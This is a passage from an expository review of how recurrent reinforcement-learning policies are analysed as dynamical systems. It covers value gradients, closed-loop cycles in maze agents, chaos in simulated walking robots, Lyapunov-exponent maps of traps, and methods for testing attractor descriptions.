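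The theory comes from Pontryagin's minimum principle, a result in control theory. Suppose that the situation changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, and that the agent pays a running cost of q(x) + ½uᵀRu. The best action at each moment minimises

H = q(x) + ½uᵀRu + λᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u)

where λ, called the co-state, equals the gradient of V along the optimal path. The minimum is at u = −R⁻¹g(x)ᵀλ. An agent that knows λ, and how its actions affect the situation, can therefore calculate the best action without knowing V itself.

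For example, suppose an agent sets the velocity u of a cart on a track and incurs a penalty at a rate of 2x² + ½u², where x is the cart's displacement from the centre. The lowest possible total future penalty is x², so the value gradient is 2x and the best velocity is −2x. At x = 3, the agent should move the cart back towards the centre at a speed of 6. If the agent has only noisy observations of the position, the best velocity is −2 times its estimate of x. A belief about the position would also include the uncertainty of that estimate, which the value gradient would not.

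Leeftink and colleagues point out that λ changes by a rule that is linear in λ plus a term that does not contain λ. Unlike ordinary LSTMs and GRUs, several recent recurrent networks update their hidden state by a rule of the same form, including minGRU, minLSTM and S6, the recurrent layer of Mamba. The researchers prove that a network of this form can reproduce λ exactly if it observes the whole situation and has the right weights. The proof does not show whether training on reward produces such a network.

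They tested this on the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a two-variable model of a nerve cell. The agent sees only the voltage and has to bring the repeatedly firing cell to rest. The researchers calculated 500 optimal trajectories and tried to predict λ from each trained network's hidden state with a linear model. A good score alone would not show that the hidden state contains the gradient. In the cart example, the gradient is twice the position, so any memory that tracked position would also appear to contain the gradient. They therefore compared each score with that of the best linear prediction from the true situation, which had an R² of about 0.87. The table gives the difference from that baseline, averaged over ten training runs. The last column is for networks also trained to make their hidden state match an estimated value gradient.

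| Network | R² relative to baseline, reward only | R² relative to baseline, with the gradient goal |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.140 | +0.066 |
| GRU | +0.003 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | +0.024 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | +0.003 | +0.060 |
| LRU | +0.008 | +0.033 |
| S6 | +0.049 | +0.060 |

When trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded the baseline. The hidden states of the other networks revealed no more about the gradient than knowledge of the situation would. When trained with the additional goal, every type except the LRU clearly exceeded the baseline, and the GRU scored highest even though it lacks the special form. The contents of the hidden state depended more on the training goal than on the type of network. Kuo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about beliefs.

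Leeftink and colleagues call the two accounts "nested rather than opposed". A belief contains enough information to calculate the best action, and the value gradient is the part of that information that determines the action. When the situation changes linearly, costs are quadratic and noise is normally distributed, the gradient is a fixed matrix multiplied by the agent's best estimate of the situation, so a decoder that finds one will usually find the other. In the FitzHugh–Nagumo experiment, most of the networks that encoded the gradient better also encoded the situation better.

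They differ on what the agent can forget. If the same action is best under two beliefs, a memory that held only the gradient could merge them. This might cause trouble later, because an agent that is unsure of its estimate should give more weight to the next observation than a confident one should. The gradient is enough to choose the current action, but not always enough to update the memory. A gradient also requires a situation that varies continuously. In the Tiger task, the tiger is behind one of two doors, so there is no gradient to calculate, and the decision to listen again depends directly on how uncertain the agent is.

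Kuo and colleagues' results count against a strict version of either account for agents trained only on reward. If a hidden state separates histories that lead to the same belief, it contains more information than the belief, and therefore also more than the gradient. The evidence for the gradient also comes from decoding in one direction, which Kuo and colleagues showed to be a weak test of equivalence, although the baseline makes the test more demanding than usual here.

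The gradient account has worked better as a way to train agents. On two simulated humanoid robots, the additional goal improved the average score of LSTM, GRU and S6 policies, and on one of the robots it removed an instability in the GRU's training. Those gains show that learning a value gradient helps a policy, which is compatible with the finding that most policies do not learn one from reward alone.

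## Analysing agent and environment as one system

Most of the analyses so far hold the network's input constant and follow its hidden state. But an agent acting in an environment is in a closed loop, where its actions change what it observes next. Its input therefore depends on its hidden state, and holding the input constant removes part of the mechanism.

The one-unit memory illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose that the agent's action is its state h(t), and that the environment responds with an observation of −c times that action, where c is a fixed number. The update rule tanh(2h(t) + x(t)) then becomes

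h(t+1) = tanh((2 − c) h(t))

If c is 0, the environment doesn't respond, and the unit holds +0.957 or −0.957 as before. If c is 1.5, the rule is tanh(0.5h(t)), so every state decays to 0 and the agent can't remember anything. If c is 4, the rule is tanh(−2h(t)), and the state alternates between +0.957 and −0.957. The network's weights are the same in all three cases. A search with the input held at zero would find the same two attractors each time, but they describe the agent's behaviour only in the first environment.

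A network can also be stable alone but unstable in its environment. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained networks to push a mass along a track and bring it to rest at a target, observing its position but not its velocity. Early in training, the network learns to push the mass back with a force proportional to its distance from the target. In a simplified linear version of the problem, the network has practically no memory at this stage, so a disturbance to its hidden state disappears after one step when the network runs alone. The combined system of network and mass has eigenvalues of 1 ± √σ, where σ is the force per unit of displacement and is negative for a push towards the target. If σ is −0.04, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, with a magnitude of 1.02. The mass then oscillates with a period of about 32 steps, and its swings grow by 2%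 per step, reaching about 2.7 times their initial size over a 50-step episode.

To stop the mass, the network has to estimate the mass's velocity from successive positions and brake. With a force of −0.04 times the displacement minus 0.4 times the velocity, for example, both eigenvalues would be 0.8 and the mass would settle. In Ger and Barak's training runs, the error stayed on a plateau until the largest eigenvalues of the combined system fell below 1 in magnitude. They also trained an identical network to imitate a finished controller's outputs on random inputs. Partway through training, this network became much worse at controlling the actual mass. Its control later recovered, but its imitation error fell only slightly during the recovery. A network with small output errors can therefore still control a system badly, because its outputs affect its next inputs.

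### The joint state and its jumps

In 1995, Beer proposed analysing agent and environment together. Coupling two dynamical systems creates a larger system, and some of its behaviour appears only while the two are coupled. Beer later argued, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, that the right unit of analysis for behaviour is the brain together with the body and its surroundings. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) make the same case for models of animals in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*.

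Li and colleagues apply this idea to recurrent policies. Their joint state is the pair (s, h), where s is the state of the environment and h is the network's hidden state. Each part has its own update rule:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

The observation o(t) depends on s(t), and the policy chooses the action a(t) from the observation and the hidden state. Both updates therefore depend only on the joint state, and the analyst no longer has to choose a constant input. If the policy samples its actions, the same joint state can have several successors, so the analyst must fix the random choices or always take the most likely action.

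Many tasks also have episodes that end when the agent reaches a goal or fails. The environment then returns to its starting state in a single step, which the ordinary update rule for s doesn't describe. Li and colleagues treat this reset as a jump that occurs whenever s enters a specified set of states, such as the goal square of a maze. In their tasks, the jump resets s but leaves h unchanged. A system that combines ordinary updates with jumps is a hybrid dynamical system.

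The jump at reset makes a new kind of limit cycle possible. In a maze, the reset closes the path from start to goal into a loop by returning the agent to the start. If the hidden state has also returned to its earlier value by then, the joint state has completed a cycle and will repeat it.

### Loops in mazes and video games

Li and colleagues tested whether trained policies settle into such cycles. Some agents navigate 10×10 grid mazes in which each square has a 30% chance of being an obstacle. The agent sees only the 3×3 block around it and can move up, down, left or right. After reaching the goal, it restarts the same maze with its memory intact, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts. Training favours a short path on the last attempt. Other agents play games from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, from 64×64-pixel colour images, and play each level two to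 five times in a row.

The researchers trained simple RNNs, GRUs and Mamba with either PPO or evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. After a few attempts at a new maze or level, the agents settled into a routine, and plots of their hidden states along the leading principal components formed loops. In the full state space, the hidden state at the end of a loop differed from its starting value by only about 0.00001, so the loops are not an artefact of plotting in two or three dimensions.

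To measure stability, Li and colleagues applied their two-run estimate of the Lyapunov exponent over a fixed number of steps, which they call a finite-time Lyapunov indicator:

λ(t, K) = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σₖ ln(δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k))

Here δ is the distance between the two runs, and the sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1. They used a horizon K of 1,000 steps. The values for trained policies were concentrated below zero in all three combinations of network and environment for which they show distributions: GRUs in mazes, and GRUs and Mamba in the game Jumper. Untrained networks had positive values.

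The sign of this indicator is more informative than its size. The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the ratio of the last distance to the first, so the intermediate distances don't affect the result. If a distance of 0.0001 shrinks to 17% of its previous value at each step, as it does in the settled one-unit memory, it reaches the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic after about 16 steps. An average over 1,000 steps would then greatly understate how quickly it shrank. A growing distance also stops growing once it is as large as the region the system moves in.

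In the mazes, the agent has only four possible moves, so a tiny displacement of its hidden state will usually leave its choices unchanged. The disturbed and undisturbed runs then receive identical observations, and the indicator measures how quickly the disturbance fades from the hidden state under those observations. It doesn't test whether the agent would recover after taking a different path.

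Larger disturbances test recovery better. Li and colleagues displaced the hidden state in many mazes and games, and in most of them it soon returned to its loop. They also show an example of recovery after a disturbance to the environment. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies, projectiles and fish move independently. The agent has to keep reacting to them, so its observations don't repeat as they do in a maze.

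### Could resets alone produce the loops?

One objection is that the resets create the cycles. Once an agent has settled on a route, it passes through the same squares and receives the same observations after each reset. Almost any network in which the influence of earlier states and inputs fades would cycle when its inputs repeat.

A theorem in Li and colleagues' paper makes this objection precise. Suppose the inputs repeat every T steps and each update multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most λ, where λ is less than 1. Over one period, the distance is multiplied by at most λᵀ. With λ = 0.9 and a 20-step route, at most 12% of an initial difference remains after each attempt. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one hidden state then returns to itself after a period, and all the others converge to its cycle. The theorem applies to any network whose updates shrink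 distances in this way, whether or not it has learned anything useful.

The direct evidence that a trained network satisfies the theorem's assumption is weak. Li and colleagues calculated Jacobians at 50 points along the loop of one GRU agent in a maze, but they left out the external inputs, so this part of their analysis covers only the isolated network. They also checked only that each eigenvalue, after subtracting 1, had a negative real part. An unstable rule can pass this test. For example, h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)) has a slope of −2 at 0, and subtracting 1 gives −3, but a small displacement from 0 at first roughly doubles in size with each step.

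Li and colleagues answer the objection about resets with an action-consistency filter. They record the observations and actions from one complete cycle, start the network from 100,000 random hidden states, and replay the observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps. The filter keeps a resulting loop only if it closes and the network outputs the recorded action at every step. Most loops fail because, although the replayed observations keep them stable, the network would take different actions in the real maze and so would stop receiving those observations. Only a few small clusters of loops pass in the trained network, and the researchers report none in random networks.

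These results show that repeating observations aren't enough for a self-sustaining cycle, and that the network must also have learned actions that produce those observations again. However, the recorded cycle comes from an agent that was already repeating its route, so at least one loop should pass the filter. The filter therefore doesn't show that the cycles would exist without resets, and Li and colleagues describe the periodic input as necessary. Starting each attempt from a different square, or using a task with no resets, would more clearly separate the effect of the resets from that of the learned actions. All of Li and colleagues' tasks were episodic, and they suggest that policies in continuing tasks may instead use fixed points or chaotic attractors.

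### Matching cycles to behaviour

Li and colleagues also asked whether similar routes correspond to nearby cycles. They converted each route into a small image that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it, so similar routes give similar images. They represented each cycle by its centre, the average of the hidden states along it. They then compared the images with the centres using canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of image values and a weighted sum of hidden-state values that correlate as strongly as possible. The method then repeats the search for further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

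The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7 for both GRU and Mamba policies, in mazes and in Procgen games. Across pairs of samples, the distances between routes also correlated with the distances between cycles, at 0.95 for Mamba in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper. Changing how quickly the images fade, or the measure of distance within them, made little difference for the maze agents.

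These correlations compare the positions of the cycles in state space, not their shapes. A small circle and a large ellipse can have the same centre, and so can two loops that the state follows in opposite directions. The route images also leave out the order in which the agent visits the squares. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the geometry of the cycles mirrors the geometry of behaviour is therefore broader than their comparison supports. Comparing the hidden states at matching points along each cycle would test that conclusion properly.

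As a control, the researchers generated 10,000 sequences of random hidden states and adjusted each state so that it produced the same action as the trained agent. The correlations fell sharply after the third pair, so matching the actions alone does not explain the result. But each random state in the control is independent of the one before and of the agent's observations. An untrained network's states would retain some information about those observations, as in Hennig and colleagues' experiments, so two similar routes might well produce similar average states and therefore correlations too. Running an untrained network on the same observations would have been a stricter control.

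The strongest evidence that the hidden state affects the agent's behaviour comes from an injection test that Li and Liu (2025) first reported in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*. A GRU agent that starts with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to explore a maze and settle on a good route. When Li and Liu started the agent with a hidden state taken from one that had already settled, it needed only about 50 steps.

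Li and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the injected state replaced by random values. The agent still settled in about 50 steps when they kept only the dimensions that correlated most strongly with the routes, but it needed about 250 steps again when they randomised those dimensions and kept the rest. The strongly correlated dimensions therefore contain the information that makes exploration unnecessary, which the correlations alone could not show.

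This result is more about what the agent's memory contains than about the cycle. A network that stored the layout of a maze at a fixed point could pass the same test, because the injection requires only one informative state. To show that the cycle itself helps, researchers would have to alter its shape or stability while leaving the stored information intact. The test also covers only GRU agents trained with evolution strategies in mazes, so it doesn't establish the same role for the cycles in Procgen or in Mamba policies.

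### Chaos behind a high score

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a very different kind of motion in simulated robots. They trained policies with the algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. Their SAC and TD3 policies choose an action from the current state alone. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment, including a recurrent memory, and trains its policy on futures that the model predicts. The seven tasks range from moving a point to a target or balancing a pole on a cart, with four state variables each, to making a two-legged walker or a "cheetah" run, with 18.

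Young and Pugeault estimated the whole Lyapunov spectrum, which has one exponent for each state variable, rather than a single exponent. As the system moves, a tiny ball of starting states stretches along some directions and shrinks along others, and each exponent is the average growth rate in one direction. The sum of the exponents is the growth rate of the ball's volume. Young and Pugeault classify a system as chaotic if the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, so that nearby trajectories separate while the volume shrinks.

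They started with displacements of 0.0001 and followed them for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps, they shrank the displacements back to a standard size to keep them small enough to measure local growth. They also reset the displacements at right angles to each other, so that they didn't all turn towards the fastest-growing direction. They averaged the results over 20 starting states and trained each policy three times.

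Without control, the largest Lyapunov exponent was 0 in every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative in the three simple tasks, so small differences between runs disappeared. Dreamer V3 made it slightly positive even in those tasks. In the four harder tasks (three with the walker and one with the cheetah), all three algorithms produced chaotic motion, although their average rewards were high. For example, the Dreamer V3 walker scored 949 out of 1,000 for walking.

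One example compares runs of an SAC walker that differ only by 0.0005 degrees in the torso's initial angle. The policy and the simulator are both deterministic. The runs stay together for about 50 steps and then separate, and their total rewards differ considerably. The rewards in the four harder tasks also had positive Lyapunov exponents. A policy can therefore have a good average score and still do badly from starting states almost identical to successful ones.

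The exponent also gives a rough limit on prediction. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the Lyapunov time as the reciprocal of the largest exponent, which is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The Dreamer V3 walker had an exponent of 0.161 per step when walking, so its Lyapunov time was about six steps. At that rate, an error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in 57 steps. Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 14 steps.

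Young and Pugeault then tried to reduce the chaos during training. They used Dreamer's model to generate three possible futures from the same state and penalised the policy for differences among them. The table gives the average exponents and rewards.

| Task | Exponent, original | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, original | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
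| Balance pole | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Swing pole up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative in only one. The standing walker improved the most. An error of 0.0001 would take 141 steps to grow to 1, up from 55. In separate tests with noisy observations, the penalty improved performance in four of six tasks and made little difference in the other two. The method can thus make policies more robust without removing the chaos. It relies on Dreamer's learned model to predict how quickly real trajectories would separate.

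Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, trace much of the chaos to the reward. The standard reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso. Controlling the exact positions of the arms and legs earns no extra reward, so differences in those positions can grow without an immediate penalty. To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault run a finished policy from 128 starting states, choose the highest-scoring run, and train the policy further to follow it. At each step, the policy receives more reward the closer it comes to the observation that follows the nearest point on the chosen run.

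This extra training reduced the exponents of SAC policies by a factor of 8 to 56, with similar or better rewards in most tasks. For the walking humanoid, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003. The exponents of PPO policies usually fell by a factor of only one to three, and the walking walker's exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053. Young and Pugeault's claim of a roughly tenfold reduction holds for SAC but not for PPO.

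The PPO results also illustrate why a low exponent does not mean a policy is good: a robot that has fallen over can be very predictable. Before the extra training, the PPO humanoid that was supposed to stand had a lower exponent than the SAC humanoid (0.012 against 0.065), but it scored 84 points to SAC's 937.

### How stable cycles and chaos can both occur

Li and colleagues describe trained policies as stable, while Young and Pugeault find chaos in most of theirs. The two results are compatible because they come from different systems. A maze agent chooses among four moves, so a tiny disturbance often has no effect on its path. A walking robot applies continuously varying forces, and a small difference in a joint angle can change when a foot touches the ground, which can make the difference larger.

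Resets also limit how far trajectories can separate. At the growth rate of the Dreamer V3 walker, an error of 0.0001 would grow to about 0.0025 in 20 steps. If the environment then returned to exactly the same starting state, the reset would erase the physical part of that error, leaving only the part in the agent's memory. Young and Pugeault's robots ran for 1,000 steps without such a reset, which gave small errors time to become large. Li and colleagues also used a 1,000-step horizon, but in tasks that repeatedly return the agent to the same place.

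The studies also measured different states. Young and Pugeault tracked the body's positions and velocities, and two of their three algorithms produced policies with no recurrent memory. Most of Li and colleagues' evidence concerns the hidden state after the agent has settled into a routine. A memory could be stable when it receives a repeating sequence of observations but become part of a chaotic system when the agent controls a different body. Similarly, the one-unit example at the start of this section behaves differently in different environments.

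The largest Lyapunov exponent of a stable gait can be 0 rather than negative. In a smoothly moving system, such as Rush and colleagues' robots, a displacement along a limit cycle persists as a shift in timing, so the largest exponent is 0. In Li and colleagues' mazes, a reset can remove such a shift, so the exponent can be negative. Stable repetition can therefore produce negative values in a maze and values near zero in a walking robot, but not a clearly positive exponent.

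A chaotic walker may still appear to follow a cycle. Its legs repeat roughly the same movement, so a plot of its first two principal components might form a thick loop, even though the exact position of each leg becomes unpredictable. The torso can still stay upright and move at the right speed, which is all the reward depends on. Measuring the Lyapunov exponents of the combined agent and environment state for a recurrent walking policy, with and without resets, would show how far the two accounts apply to the same agent.

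### Mapping barriers and traps

An exponent averaged over many starting states doesn't show where an agent runs into problems. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) calculate a separate exponent for each starting state and plot the results as a map. In *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023) had already used such maps for agents steering through flowing fluids.

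Nasir and Zenati cover the state space with a grid, run the policy for T steps from every point, and compare where neighbouring points end up. If J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state, the exponent at s is

σ(s) = (1/T) × ln √λₘₐₓ(JᵀJ)

The square root of the largest eigenvalue λₘₐₓ is the greatest factor by which the policy and environment stretch a small displacement over T steps. A ridge of high values separates starting states that lead to different outcomes. For example, an agent that starts on one side of the ridge might pass an obstacle on the left, while an agent that starts on the other side passes it on the right.

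A second map shows where trajectories collect. Nasir and Zenati start many runs at random, count how many end in each place, and look for peaks away from the goal. They add up the heights of the important peaks and divide by the height of the peak at the goal. Some of these peaks may only be stops on the way to the goal, so Nasir and Zenati start new runs at each one and weight it by the fraction of those runs that fail to reach the goal. The weighted score is high only if the agent gets stuck, so it measures unintended trap states.

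The two scores can lead to very different conclusions. In one task, an agent has to go around a U-shaped obstacle. After 750 training episodes, both scores were 1.98, so none of the new runs from the extra peaks reached the goal. After 1,200 episodes, the unweighted score was still 1.23, but the weighted score had fallen to 0.07. Trajectories still collected in places other than the goal, but the agent almost always moved on from them. In another maze, which had scattered blocks, a weighted score of 0.055 was a sign of a small trap that remained at the end of training.

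The clearest case is a policy for LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Nasir and Zenati used one that other people had trained and published. Both scores were 3.90, which means that the peaks away from the pad outweighed the one on it and that no run from those peaks reached the pad. Policies that drove a car out of a valley and balanced a pendulum had scores of 0.

Average reward can hide such a trap. If one policy earns 950 points from every starting state, and another earns 1,000 points from 95% of them but gets stuck and earns nothing from the other 5%, both average 950. The map shows which starting states make the second policy fail, so an engineer can retrain the policy on those states or keep the agent away from them.

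Saliency maps are also poorly suited to finding traps, because a trap depends on a sequence of actions. For example, an agent might move right from one square and left from the next, and so alternate between them forever. A saliency map could correctly identify the wall or opening that influenced each move, but each move could look reasonable on its own, so one would have to follow the resulting states to see the fault.

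The barriers need more careful interpretation than the traps. Nasir and Zenati measure safety by averaging the exponent over the squares next to obstacles, assuming that strong separation there means the policy avoids the obstacles. This score rose sharply with training in two of their three mazes, but in the maze with scattered blocks it fell from 0.085 to 0.081. Neighbouring trajectories can separate near an obstacle for many reasons, so a high score doesn't establish that the policy avoids it. Counting collisions after small disturbances would test avoidance more directly.

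The LunarLander map covers only two of the eight state variables, horizontal and vertical position, with the velocities and angle set to zero. A real descent rarely passes through such states. Nasir and Zenati also report no reward or landing rate for the policy, so their results don't show that ordinary testing would have missed the problem. All of their policies are memoryless. A map for a recurrent policy would also need to include the hidden state, and a grid with just ten values for each of 128 hidden units would have 10¹²⁸ points. In practice, an analyst would have to limit the map to a small region around the states the agent visits.

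The exponents can also guarantee that two runs end close together, but the guarantee is very conservative. For the pendulum, the largest exponent near the upright position was 0.716 over 20 steps. To guarantee that two runs end within 0.05 of each other, they must start within 0.05 × e^(−0.716 × 20) of each other, which is about 0.00000003. The pendulum settles from much farther away than this. The bound is so strict because the formula uses the worst stretching found anywhere in the region.

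Other methods map where a policy succeeds without measuring how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. *Morse Graphs* (2022) divides the state space into cells, runs short trajectories from them, and combines the results into a graph of possible movements between regions. The graph shows attractors and their basins at the resolution of the cells. The method works for both learned and conventional controllers.

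In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) estimate the goal's basin for policies that turn or move an object to a target position. For each starting state, they sum the squared distance from the goal over all future steps. If the goal is a stable fixed point to which nearby states converge exponentially, this sum is finite for all states in the basin and no others. A neural network can learn the sum from single steps, because the sum at one state equals the squared distance there plus the sum at the next state. Tariq and colleagues then choose a limit so that every state with a predicted sum below it should lead to the goal.

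Training for reward did not guarantee that the goal was a fixed point, because a policy might output a small movement when the object was already in place. The researchers first had to subtract that output. They then checked the eigenvalues of the combined system at the goal and kept a policy only if the largest magnitude was at most 0.99. They could verify the basins rigorously for rotations in a plane, but in the more complicated cases they tested them by sampling and by searching for counterexamples.

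For rotations, a policy of this kind cannot reach the goal from some starting states. For example, a policy might turn a pointer on a dial clockwise from one side of the target and anticlockwise from the other. If its output varies continuously around the dial, it must pass through zero somewhere on the far side, where the pointer stays still. Tariq and colleagues prove that a second fixed point also exists for rotations in three dimensions. A high average reward does not reveal this point, because random starting states almost never coincide with it.

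The basin also changes when the hardware changes. If a motor turns an object less than the policy commands, or around a slightly different axis, the same network is now part of a different closed loop. Tariq and colleagues recalculated the basins for 55 such cases without retraining the policies. In simulations of a small satellite and an underwater vehicle, no trajectory that started inside an estimated basin left it, even when the underwater vehicle had faulty motors.

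## Testing whether a dynamical description is correct

A line of slow points or a closed loop in a trained network is a hypothesis about how the network works. The same recordings often fit several hypotheses, so the proposed structure has to pass tests that were not used to propose it. The table lists five such tests, roughly in order of how much work they take.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
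| Does the simplified system predict the network's next states? | It follows the network for as long as the task lasts | It works only for single steps, or no better than assuming that nothing changes |
| Do pushes to the hidden state have the predicted effects? | Pushes across the attractor die away, and pushes along it persist | Pushes in random directions do the same |
| Do control networks lack the structure? | Neither untrained networks nor networks made to output the same actions have it | One of these controls has it too |
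| Does the structure recur? | Networks with other random seeds and architectures develop it | Only the network in the paper has it |
| Could another mechanism produce the same behaviour? | An experiment separates the rivals and favours the proposed one | The rivals fit equally well |

### Prediction, pushes and controls

A simplified system can pass the first test in one part of state space and fail it in another. Linearising the one-unit memory at +0.957 gives a rule that shrinks the distance to the attractor to 17% at each step. From a state of 0.762, this linear rule predicts 0.925, close to the true next state of 0.909. From −0.160, which is in the other basin, it predicts 0.772, but the true next state is −0.310.

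Single-step prediction is too easy a test when a network changes slowly. If a stored value shrinks by 1% per step, a model that assumes no change is off by only about 1% at each step, but after 69 steps its prediction is twice the true value. The analyst should therefore start the network and the model in the same state, give them the same inputs, and let each run without correction for a whole trial. The linearised sentiment classifier lost much of its accuracy over whole reviews, so it would fail this stricter test.

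Pushing the network's state tests stability more directly. The one-unit memory, settled at +0.957, should recover from any downward push smaller than 0.957 and flip after a larger one. An experimenter can therefore increase the push until the memory flips and compare the result with the predicted border. When Rush and colleagues pushed the walking robot's hidden state, the effects were mostly those expected of a limit cycle. A very large push is hard to interpret because it can move the state to a region that the network never visits on its own, where the network may fail for unrelated reasons.

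Untrained networks control for structure that comes from the architecture. A recurrent network with random weights may already converge when its input is constant, so convergence alone is not evidence of learning. Networks made to output the same actions control for structure that comes from the outputs. Any network that produces a sine wave must contain oscillating activity, whatever its mechanism.

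### The same fixed points in thousands of networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks to find out how much structure recurs across networks. They combined four types of recurrent network with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points. The tasks were Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory and sine wave tasks, and an integration task in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals and ignores the other.

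The researchers first compared the shapes of the networks' trajectories. For each pair of networks, they applied canonical correlation analysis to the leading principal components of the hidden states. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

They then compared fixed points. For the three-bit memory, they started each network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where it went. This gave a graph with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. The graphs were very similar across architectures, with eight attractors joined by saddle points, as in Sussillo and Barak's network. The sine-wave networks also had an unstable fixed point inside each oscillation. On the integration task, all the networks had approximate line attractors, although the arrangement of the points varied with the activation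 function. The simplest networks integrated the signal with a single eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks used many eigenvalues.

On the integration task, an untrained network could also resemble a trained one in shape more closely than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. A high similarity score may therefore reflect the activation function, and does not show that two networks perform the same computation.

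The agreement between fixed-point graphs is somewhat overstated, because the method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the rest, which made up less than 10% of the population but were the most likely to differ. The number of fixed points is also a poor basis for comparing line attractors, because tiny changes to the weights break them up into different numbers of points.

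### Why exact line attractors break and useful ones survive

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this fragility with two units that inhibit each other. If w is the strength of the inhibition, the states change at the rates

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁)

When w is exactly 1, neither unit changes as long as x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither value is negative. These states form a line attractor, and the difference between the two units can store any number from −1 to 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens for other values of w. While both units receive enough input to stay active,

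d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (w − 1)(x₁ − x₂)

If w is 0.99, the difference decays to zero and the line collapses to one attractor in the middle. If w is 1.01, the difference grows until one unit switches off, which leaves an attractor at each end and a saddle between them. Only w = 1 preserves the line. In a larger network, one eigenvalue must also have an exact value all along the line, and almost any change to the weights will change that value. Training changes the weights in finite, often noisy steps, so it has practically no chance of producing an exact line attractor.

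The stored value can still last long enough to be useful. With w = 0.99, the difference between the units takes 100 units of time to fall to 37% of its original size. After 10 units of time it has shrunk by less than 10%, or by only 1% if w = 0.999. A disturbance across the line falls to 37% in about half a unit of time.

A theorem by Neil Fenichel explains why this happens in general. If a bounded line, ring or surface of fixed points strongly attracts nearby states, a slightly displaced version with the same overall shape remains after any sufficiently small, smooth change to the system. It still attracts nearby states, but the state may now drift slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues prove that the average error in the stored value after time t is at most t times the fastest drift. For the two units with w = 0.99, the fastest drift is about 0.007, so the average error after 10 units of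 time is at most 0.07. They also prove that, conversely, if the drift is slow enough compared with the attraction, some change to the system no larger than the fastest drift would make the attractor exact.

The surviving structure can have very different fixed points. The researchers made small random changes to a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, which stores the direction in a ring of fixed points. These changes broke the ring into 2 to 12 fixed points. They also trained networks to remember a direction or keep track of it while turning. Most of these networks had a slow ring of alternating attractors and saddles, and a few had limit cycles. Networks that were equally accurate over the 256 steps used in training could differ greatly long afterwards, once their states had drifted to the nearest attractor. All the networks were trained with noise in their hidden states,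 which favours solutions that attract nearby states, so the results may not extend to networks trained without it.

A network with 4 fixed points and one with 12 may use the same mechanism. A better test for a line or ring attractor than counting fixed points is to measure how long states take to reach it and how long they take to drift along it. The description is good if states reach the attractor in much less time than the task lasts, but take much longer than the task to drift along it.

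### Comparing motion instead of shape

*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares how networks' states change over time. DSA doesn't match fixed points, so it can compare networks that have different numbers of them. Comparing only the shapes of trajectories can miss differences in dynamics. For example, a state moving along a curve towards a point attractor can trace the same shape as a state that inputs are pushing along a line attractor, but the two networks would respond differently if the inputs stopped.

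DSA has four steps. The analyst records time series from both networks and converts each into a longer list of measurements, for example by adding earlier states to the current one. With enough suitable measurements, a linear rule can approximate a nonlinear system. The analyst then fits a matrix to each network that predicts the next measurements from the current ones. The last step compares the matrices A and B:

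d(A, B) = min over Q of ‖A − QBQᵀ‖

Q can be any rotation or reflection, so two networks that differ only in the orientation of their axes have a distance of zero. In four case studies, Ostrow and colleagues found that DSA distinguished the dynamics of recurrent networks better than comparisons of shape did.

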